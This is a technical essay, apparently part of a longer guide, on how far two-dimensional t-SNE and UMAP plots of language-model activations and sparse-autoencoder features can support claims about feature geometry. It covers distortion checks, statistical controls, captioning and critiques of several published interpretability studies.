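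The distortions package, which Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă describe in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, draws an ellipse at each dot to show local stretching. It measures how quickly the plot coordinates change in each direction across a point's neighbors in the original space. A large ellipse means that the plot has spread the region out, and an elongated one means that it has stretched one direction more than another. In their test, UMAP drew a loose and a tight cloud at similar sizes, but the ellipses were larger over the tight cloud, revealing the difference in spread that the plot had lost.

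The package also flags broken neighborhoods. It sorts pairs of neighbors into bins by their original distance and treats a pair as an outlier if its distance in the plot is far from what is typical for its bin. A point is flagged if enough of its pairs are outliers. In a UMAP plot of a 10,000-point scan of a mammoth skeleton, the package flagged 425 points, many of them at the shoulders, which are close together on the animal but far apart in the plot. In t-SNE plots of 2,000 hydra cells, flags appeared in the gaps between clusters at a perplexity of 80, where neighboring cells had ended up on opposite sides, and along the outer edge at a perplexity of 500.

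The ellipses are based on the assumption that the data around each point form roughly a two-dimensional sheet. Activation vectors may vary in dozens of directions around a point, and one ellipse can't represent that. The flags depend on thresholds that the user sets. They also mark pairs that are unusual for the plot, so a plot that scatters every neighborhood equally badly could have few flags.

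Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, built a test with an explicit comparison to chance. For each cell, scDEED makes two lists of page distances. The first covers the nearest half of all cells on the page, in order. The second covers the nearest half in the original space, ordered by original distance. If the plot has kept the order, the lists are identical and their correlation is 1. scDEED then shuffles each gene's values across the cells, makes a plot of the shuffled data and computes the same correlations. A cell is "dubious" if its correlation is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled ones, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th. (This label has nothing to do with the trustworthiness score.)

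In a t-SNE plot of the hydra cells with a perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the cells were dubious and 92.84% were trustworthy. One type of neuron appeared as two separate islands, although the cells in both had nearly the same gene activity. One of the islands was made up of dubious cells. Xia and colleagues then searched for the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells. At a perplexity of 230, only 0.51% of the cells were dubious and the two islands had merged.

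The same dataset had lost more than 80% of its close neighbors by one measure and was over 90% trustworthy by another. scDEED looks at half the dataset around each cell, compares the plot with PCA output instead of gene vectors, and tests only whether a cell scores better than shuffled data, so it is useful for finding misplaced islands. But a dot it labels "trustworthy" can still have the wrong immediate neighbors. Liu and colleagues' scores for points near a jump measure another kind of error.

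### Two controls

scDEED's shuffling works for any set of activation vectors. The researcher shuffles each entry separately across the vectors, so that entry 1 of one vector may end up with entry 2 of another, and then runs the whole pipeline again with the same preprocessing and settings. Each entry keeps its mean and variance, and the average squared distance between vectors stays the same. All relationships between entries disappear.

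This control is easy to beat, because any correlation between entries makes the real data look more organized. The normal control suggested earlier for checking clusters is stricter, because it also matches the covariance of the real data. Drawing it doesn't require computing the covariance matrix. With m as the mean of the n real vectors, each control vector is

m + (1/√(n − 1)) · Σᵢ gᵢ·(xᵢ − m)

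where the gᵢ are fresh random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The control data have the same principal components as the real data, with the same share of variance in each, but no gaps, rings or curves. For example, if two clouds with a standard deviation of 1 lie 24 apart, the control is a single cloud with a standard deviation of about 12 along that line.

Controls are most useful when a silhouette score is circular because the cluster labels came from the plot itself. The circularity is harmless if the researcher clusters the control plot in the same way and compares the two scores. Twenty control draws show how much the score varies by chance, and a real score within that range is no evidence of structure beyond the covariance. The cause of a score outside that range remains unclear, because a few extremely long vectors or a strong hub can also set activations apart from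 normally distributed data. It's best to remove these first.

### What the caption should report

de Bodt and colleagues advise telling readers which conclusions a plot allows. For t-SNE and UMAP, that includes a warning that the distances between clusters and their placement may not be meaningful. If a plot is important to the argument, they recommend reporting a quality score such as the fraction of preserved neighbors. The methods section should also state whether the plot prompted any later analysis. They also recommend equal scales on both axes and a random drawing order, so that one group doesn't cover another.

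For activation vectors, the caption should also give the model, layer and token position, the rule for choosing inputs, and the source of the labels.

### An illustration with 10,000 vectors

In this invented example, a researcher collects a 4,096-entry activation vector from each of 10,000 documents. Each document comes labeled with one of five subjects, with 2,000 documents per subject. UMAP draws five islands, and the researcher runs the same pipeline on both controls.

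| Score | Activation vectors | Normal control | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 10 neighbors | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Recall, 1,000 neighbors | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Trustworthiness, 10 neighbors | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Silhouette of clusters found in the plot | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The silhouette score of the subjects is 0.03 in the original space and 0.45 in the plot. Neighbor accuracy for the subject labels is 0.91 in the original space and 0.88 in the plot, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Distances between the five subject averages in the original space correlate at 0.35 with those in the plot. Recall with 10 neighbors is 0.17 for four of the subjects and 0.07 for the fifth.

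The accuracy is the strongest result. The labels come from outside the data, and the plot loses little of what the vectors contain, so a dot's position is a good guide to its subject. The trustworthiness score of 0.93 means a penalty of about 6,990 per point, spread over 8.5 false neighbors, so the average false neighbor is about the 830th nearest in the original vectors. Most false neighbors are probably other documents on the same subject, but the plot is unsuitable for finding the documents most similar to a given one.

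The islands make the subjects look more distinct than they are. The silhouette score rises from 0.03 in the original space to 0.45 in the plot, so the width of the gaps comes mostly from UMAP. The clusters found in the plot score 0.48, but clusters in the normal control score 0.41, so the 0.48 is only weak evidence of real clusters. A correlation of 0.35 over ten distances could easily be chance, so the researcher shouldn't describe two subjects as related just because their islands are adjacent. The average recall doesn't show that the fifth subject's recall is low, and the researcher should check any pattern inside that island in the original vectors.

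A caption for this plot could read:

> This UMAP plot (umap-learn 0.5.7, n_neighbors 15, min_dist 0.1, cosine distance, default initialization) shows 10,000 activation vectors, each taken from the last token of one document at layer 20. Colors show the subjects assigned by the document collection. The plot keeps 15% of each vector's 10 nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1% by chance and 4% for the normal control, but only 7% for the fifth subject. The subjects' silhouette score is 0.03 in the original space and 0.45 in the plot. Gaps between islands and the islands' sizes and positions should not be interpreted. The supplement has plots with n_neighbors from 10 to 200.

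## Judging published claims about feature geometry

### Maps of decoder directions

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran UMAP on the decoder directions of three dictionaries together, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. They had already noticed that features come in families. For example, the smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while the middle one has three and the largest has many more. The base64 features formed a cluster in the UMAP plot, and so did the Arabic script features. Bricken and colleagues wrote that this "confirms" that similar features have small angles between their directions.

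UMAP is weak evidence for that claim about neighbors, because it places every direction near others on the map, even if the direction has no close neighbors in the original space. The cosine similarities between the features would settle the question, and a short list of them would have been better evidence than the map. Among 20,992 random directions in 512 dimensions, the same number and dimension as in this set, a direction's nearest neighbor would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.18. Two base64 features with a similarity of 0.5 would be far closer than that.

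Bricken and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on directions. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity between the two features' activities twice, once on the tokens where the first feature fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. For example, if a broad feature fires equally on four tokens and a narrow one on two of them, the values are 0.71 and 1, so they keep 1. A narrow feature inside a broad one therefore gets a strong link to it. The links show how three features for technical text in the smallest dictionary divide into finer ones in the larger dictionaries, and sometimes merge again.

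The features' effects on the model's predictions also support grouping them into families. A general feature for mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" more likely, while a finer one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". So the families would be just as believable without the map. The paper gives no evidence that the gaps between the islands, or their arrangement, mean anything.

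Some researchers concluded from maps like this one that the placement of feature directions carries information that the superposition hypothesis leaves out. In its simplest form, the hypothesis treats feature directions as nearly perpendicular vectors whose exact placement doesn't matter, as long as they interfere little with one another. These researchers argue that a UMAP plot of such directions would look random, but the actual plots show topics and subtopics.

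The conclusion is probably right, but the map adds little evidence for it. With cosine distance, UMAP uses only the similarities between pairs of directions. These similarities determine how the directions are arranged, apart from rotation and reflection, so anything real in the map is already in the table of similarities. If related features are consistently more similar than unrelated ones, then which features interfere with each other can't be arbitrary. A plot with a lot of visible structure is weaker evidence, since UMAP also produced groups from Irizarry's 100 points drawn from a single normal distribution. A fair comparison would need a map of the same number of random directions, made with the same settings.

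Critics of the argument also pointed out that a researcher who looks through two-dimensional views of a five-dimensional group of features will notice circles and miss shapes that need more than two dimensions. Some two-dimensional views of a four-dimensional cube also look round.

In one informal experiment, a team clustered the decoder directions of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, instead of only drawing them. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. They seem to have clustered the directions themselves by cosine similarity and used UMAP for the drawings, but they also describe UMAP as a preprocessing step and don't say how many dimensions it reduced the data to. The order matters because clusters found in UMAP's output would reflect any gaps UMAP introduced.

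HDBSCAN labeled more than 90% of Gemma's features as noise at every layer. In GPT-2, the share of features that joined a cluster peaked at about 35%, at one layer. The clusters that formed make sense. One has 17 features for compass directions, and another has eight for days of the week and "yesterday". But the team's UMAP plots show only the features that joined a cluster. Leaving out the others removes most of the dots that could have filled the space between clusters, much like the "illusory gap" that Dooms and Gauderis warn about. The team also noted that the maps of adjacent layers look alike, an observation based only on the plots. Matching the features of two layers by the texts on which they fire would test it.

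Researchers still use such maps as evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) compared two versions of a classifier that detects signs of suicide risk in Reddit posts, one trained on real posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and posts that ChatGPT had written to cover neglected topics. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on each classifier, labeled each feature with the topic on which it was most active on average, and plotted the decoder directions with UMAP. In the classifier trained on the mixture, topics such as immigration and family issues had more features, and those features looked more compact. The researchers concluded that this classifier represents those topics more clearly.

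The comparison of compactness relies on UMAP, which doesn't preserve how spread out a group is, and the two classifiers' maps have no common scale. Computing the average similarity among a topic's feature directions would have tested the claim. Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may depend on UMAP's settings and that they didn't test whether the features influence the classifier's decisions.

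Separate evidence came from the cosine distance between the average feature activity on posts about a topic and on unrelated Reddit posts. This distance was larger in the classifier with mixed training data for 11 of 13 topics, for example 0.199 instead of 0.015 for immigration. But all the topic posts were synthetic, while the unrelated posts were real. A classifier trained on synthetic posts may have learned to recognize synthetic writing, which would increase the distance for almost any topic. Comparing the synthetic posts on different topics with one another would avoid this problem.

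### Lobes

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a two-dimensional plot only as an illustration. They asked whether features that tend to fire together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. They used the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, to measure how strongly two features fire together. For example, if two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, phi is 0 when they overlap in 10 blocks, as chance predicts, and 0.44 when they overlap in 50.

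A clustering algorithm used these values, without the features' directions, to divide the features into two or three "lobes". Li and colleagues then colored a t-SNE plot of the directions by lobe, and each lobe occupied its own region. The features in one lobe fired mostly on code and mathematics, according to the source labels that came with the documents.

Two tests that didn't use t-SNE supported this. In the first, Li and colleagues clustered the features again using only their directions, then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the new clusters matched the original ones. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. In the second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it hadn't seen, it beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

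These figures leave almost no doubt that a relationship exists, but they don't measure its strength. With 16,000 features and two lobes of equal size, the agreement score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006 across shuffles, so an excess of 954 standard deviations could be a score of just 0.06, where 1 means identical groupings. Some relationship is also unsurprising, because features with similar directions will usually respond to some of the same activation vectors.

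The tests also don't show that the lobes are separate groups, because the clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests, even from an evenly spread cloud. Li and colleagues did measure how much lower the entropy of the whole cloud of directions is than that of a normal distribution with the same covariance. They called the difference the clustering entropy, since a clumpy cloud has lower entropy than a smooth one. However, they describe the middle layers both as strongly clustered and as having reduced clustering entropy, which by their definition would mean weaker clustering. The finding that features that fire together tend to have similar directions does hold up, and it doesn't depend on the t-SNE plot.

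### The rainbow serpent

*Embryology of a Language Model*, from the research group Timaeus, draws many more conclusions from a UMAP plot. It studies a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each dot in its plots represents a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head, rather than by an activation vector.

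To define a susceptibility, imagine small random changes to the model's weights, in which changes that harm the model's overall performance are rarer. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For a head C and a token, the susceptibility is

−Cov( rise in overall loss when only C changes, loss on this token − overall loss )

If the changes to C that harm the model overall also make this token especially hard to predict, the number is negative, and the researchers say the head "expresses" the token. If those changes make the token easier to predict, the number is positive, and the head "suppresses" it.

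They ran UMAP on these vectors after 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 training steps, reducing the data to three dimensions and printing flat views of the result. The plot showed a long, thin body, which they called the rainbow serpent because they colored the tokens by eight patterns, such as word starts, numbers and spacing.

The body is long in the original data too. The first principal component holds 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. The 16 heads' numbers therefore rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of about 0.95, and tokens differ mainly in whether the heads as a whole express or suppress them. At the end of training, the first two components together hold 97.8% of the variance, so a two-dimensional PCA plot would lose very little of it.

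The researchers also drew the two components as lines on the plot, by constructing points along each component and letting UMAP place them. This is weak evidence of where the components run, because UMAP places a new point near whichever old points are closest. Coloring each dot by its score on the component would have been more direct. Most of their other conclusions have support that doesn't depend on UMAP:

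| Conclusion | Evidence without UMAP |
|---|---|
| Tokens differ mainly in overall expression or suppression | The share of variance in the first component |
| Token patterns occupy different regions | Particular patterns dominate the tokens with extreme scores on each component |
| The body thickens as the model learns to repeat earlier sequences | The second component's share of the variance among such tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4% |
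| Spacing tokens form a "fin", ordered by how many spacing tokens come before them | Average susceptibilities shift with the number of preceding spacing tokens |
| The fin detaches from the body and later reattaches | None |

The thickening is the best supported of the changes during training. The researchers attribute it to the induction circuit, a group of heads that helps the model repeat sequences. After "the cat" has appeared once, for example, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Earlier work had identified these heads. In each layer, the second component gives its highest weights to the heads one would expect. The same is true in three other models that the researchers trained from different random starts. The change in variance occurred between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the circuit was forming.

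The fin is the paper's main discovery, and the researchers found it because of UMAP. It consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens farther out along the fin follow more of them, in some cases hundreds. The fin is invisible in a PCA plot of the first three components, where its tokens sit in the middle of the serpent's head. The researchers infer that the information separating the fin lies in the fourth component or later. The fourth component holds 0.33% of the variance, so the tokens' spread along it is about 17 times smaller than along the first. UMAP can thus make a small difference easy to see, but the fin's size in the plot doesn't show how small the difference is.

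The check against the original numbers supports part of this finding. For each head, the researchers averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens preceded by at least 1 other spacing token, then at least 2, and so on up to 80. The averages shift as the minimum increases. Part of the smoothness comes from the method, because each group contains all the later ones. The trend does show that the heads' effects on a spacing token depend on how many spacing tokens precede it.

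The researchers conclude that the model has structure for "counting" spacing tokens, but say they can't yet explain how it works. Simpler explanations are possible. Another space is easier to predict after 20 spaces than after one, and long runs of spaces occur mostly in certain kinds of text, such as code. One could distinguish these explanations by inserting extra spaces into a fixed text and checking whether the model's predictions follow the exact count.

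The evidence for the detachment is much weaker. At step 9,000, a cluster of spacing tokens lay apart from the body, and it stayed apart when the researchers raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125. By step 17,500 it had rejoined the body at one end, and by the end of training it was attached at both. Raising n_neighbors to 125 is a mild test in a set of 260,000 tokens, about 42,000 of which are spacing tokens. Long runs of spaces probably give many tokens nearly identical vectors. If more than 125 of them are nearly identical, all their nearest neighbors lie inside the cluster at both settings, and UMAP detaches the cluster however narrow the gap is. The researchers' wider sweep, up to the equivalent of 8,000 neighbors, would be a better test, but they report the detachment specifically only up to 125.

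All four models have a fin, but the cluster detached in only two of them, and the researchers don't know why. The models may have developed differently, or a few links between neighbors may have determined whether UMAP drew a gap in each case. Counting the links between the fin and the body at each checkpoint, using the 16 original numbers, would distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers argue that their findings are not artifacts of UMAP, because they concern large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other. That is true of the coloring, where tokens of one pattern have similar vectors, but not of the detachment and reattachment, since UMAP can add or remove gaps.

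### Structure the model may not use

Even a shape that clearly exists in the original vectors may play no part in what the model does. Activations are computed from the input, so they inherit regularities from the data. Suppose a network receives people's ages and years of birth and uses them in two unrelated calculations. If all the data come from one year, the pairs of numbers lie almost exactly on a line. The activations may contain this line too, although nothing in the network depends on it.

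The units researchers find can also differ from the ones the model uses. For example, a model might represent colored shapes so that later layers read color and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles will tend to learn one feature for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two. A plot would correctly show four groups, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model works with four categories. Some variation is also a by-product of the computation. If ten neurons together approximate x², the next layer may read only one combination of them, but the activations also vary in other directions.

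Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles, in calendar order, but these shapes have no obvious use. On questions such as which day is two days from Monday, the model got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. Guessing among the days or months would give about 7 and 12. The model may use the circles for something else, but a plot can't show whether it does, or for what.

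### Interventions

Engels and colleagues found the circles without t-SNE or UMAP. In their PCA plots, the first component mostly measured how strongly the features fired, and the circles appeared in the second and third components. Each full shape is therefore closer to a cone.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used a large search to find circular arrangements of days, months and years. It grouped GPT-2's features into 1,000 clusters and scored how hard each cluster's shape was to split into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Most clusters showed nothing of obvious interest, and among about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, only the days and months stood out. A search this large will turn up a few round shapes by luck, but luck is unlikely to put the months in calendar order, because twelve months can go around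 a circle in about 20 million different orders.

The interventions tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions. The researchers took the activation vectors for the day or month in the question, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these components to positions on a circle. They then replaced, for example, the position for Monday with the position for Thursday, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all questions.

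After this change, only the position on the circle indicated which day the question was about. In the early layers, the change shifted the answers nearly as much as replacing the whole vector did. The models therefore don't need a separate component for each day. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to 2,100 positions inside, on and outside the circle in Mistral's layer 5, and the model's answer changed with the angle.

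They also connected this result to the shape that the sparse autoencoder had revealed, by fitting a circle in the plane that the clustering had found at Mistral's layer 8 and repeating the intervention there. They measured each intervention by the average difference between the model's scores for the original and new answers (original minus new). The difference was −2.01, which means the new answer was roughly 7 times as likely as the original. For the circle they had fitted directly to the activations, it was −2.58, or roughly 13 times as likely. The plane from the autoencoder also worked two layers earlier, with a difference of −2.32, while the directly fitted circle from layer 8 had almost no effect there. This is unusually good evidence, because it shows that the model's answers depend on the same plane that the search had found.

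The evidence that the circle is continuous is weaker. Vectors for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted toward Sunday and Tuesday, respectively. But the plotted vectors come from layer 30, after Mistral has copied the day to the end of the question in layers 15 to 17. The experiment shows that in-between positions exist, but not that the model uses them for calendar arithmetic.

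In 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tested curved shapes by moving activations along them. *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes their test on a small model of a simulated car in a valley. The model predicts the next image from an image of the car and a push to the left or right. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the activations for different car positions, which formed a bent string. Moving an activation along the curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly along the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image. Some straight lines crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position that belonged there.

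Comparing the curved path with a straight one between the same endpoints is a better test than steering along the curve alone. However, the straight path leaves the region where the model's activations normally lie, and a network may behave badly on any unfamiliar vector. The smooth movement shows that the model treats each point on the curve as the matching position, but showing that the model depends on the curvature would take an experiment on the calculation that uses the position.

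In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that differ mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, age, day or color. (Researchers use "manifold" for a curved shape with few dimensions.) PCA of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 19 showed smooth curves. When they moved activations gradually from one group's average to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

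This shows that the positions matter to the output. The smoothness is less informative, because a network's output usually changes gradually when its activations do, whatever shape they lie on. A more informative test would move the activations from Monday to Thursday in a straight line and check whether the output still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, as it should on a path along the curve. The shapes also come from sentences written to vary in one respect, so they may be harder to find in ordinary text.

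### Why a map of features can miss a curve

Bhalla and colleagues also studied how sparse autoencoders represent these curves, which matters for any map of decoder directions. An autoencoder could represent a curve with a few features that are all active along the whole curve, like coordinates, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. On Llama, five types of autoencoder fell between these two, using many overlapping features that each covered part of a curve. The researchers call this dilution.

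They then tested five ways to find the features that belong to the same curve. Comparing decoder directions failed. The two methods that worked best were based on which features fire together. One was an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or separately after accounting for all the others. The test covered only nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature, so it shows that directional similarity can fail but not how often it does.

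This seems to conflict with the search by Engels and colleagues, which found the weekdays by directional similarity. The number of features may explain the difference. If seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which is enough to link the days into a chain. If only four are evenly spaced around it, adjacent ones have a similarity of 0. Nothing in those similarities would lead UMAP to place the four features together, so a map of the dictionary would scatter them among unrelated features.

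Simple measures of firing together can also miss related features that rarely fire together. A feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday rarely fire on the same token, so a measure that counts shared tokens gives them a similarity near zero. The Ising model can still link them, because features that almost never fire together get a strong negative connection. With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the curves for temperature and color, and found a new one that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. Their evidence for the new curve is its shape and the texts that activate it, which leaves open whether the model uses it.

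Feature labels don't solve the problem, because each label describes only part of the curve. Goodfire found a shape on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The 23 autoencoder features that make it up have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and legal terms such as "Petitioner". A reader of a labeled map would have little reason to connect them. The temperature curve is easier to recognize because its features, listed in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, include one for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

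### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the five claims that people make from two-dimensional plots, the minimum evidence each one needs beyond the plot, and the case above that comes closest to providing that evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence beyond the plot | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| These points are neighbors | Their similarities in the original space, compared with those of random pairs | Li and colleagues, who compared directions with firing patterns |
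| There are separate groups | The same groups in both halves of the original vectors, and no such groups in a normal control | None. The detached fin in *Embryology of a Language Model* has only a sweep of settings |
| This group is nearer to that one, or more spread out | Distances between group averages and within groups in the original space, with equal group sizes | Ghanadian and colleagues, whose distances compare synthetic posts with real ones |
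| These points form a continuous curve, ring or sheet | An unbroken chain of neighbors in the original space or, for separate values such as weekdays, distances that follow the known order | Engels and colleagues, whose circles follow the calendar |
| The model uses this shape | A change to the activations along the shape that alters the output as predicted, compared with a change of equal size off the shape | Engels and colleagues, who changed the day on the circle and averaged out everything else |
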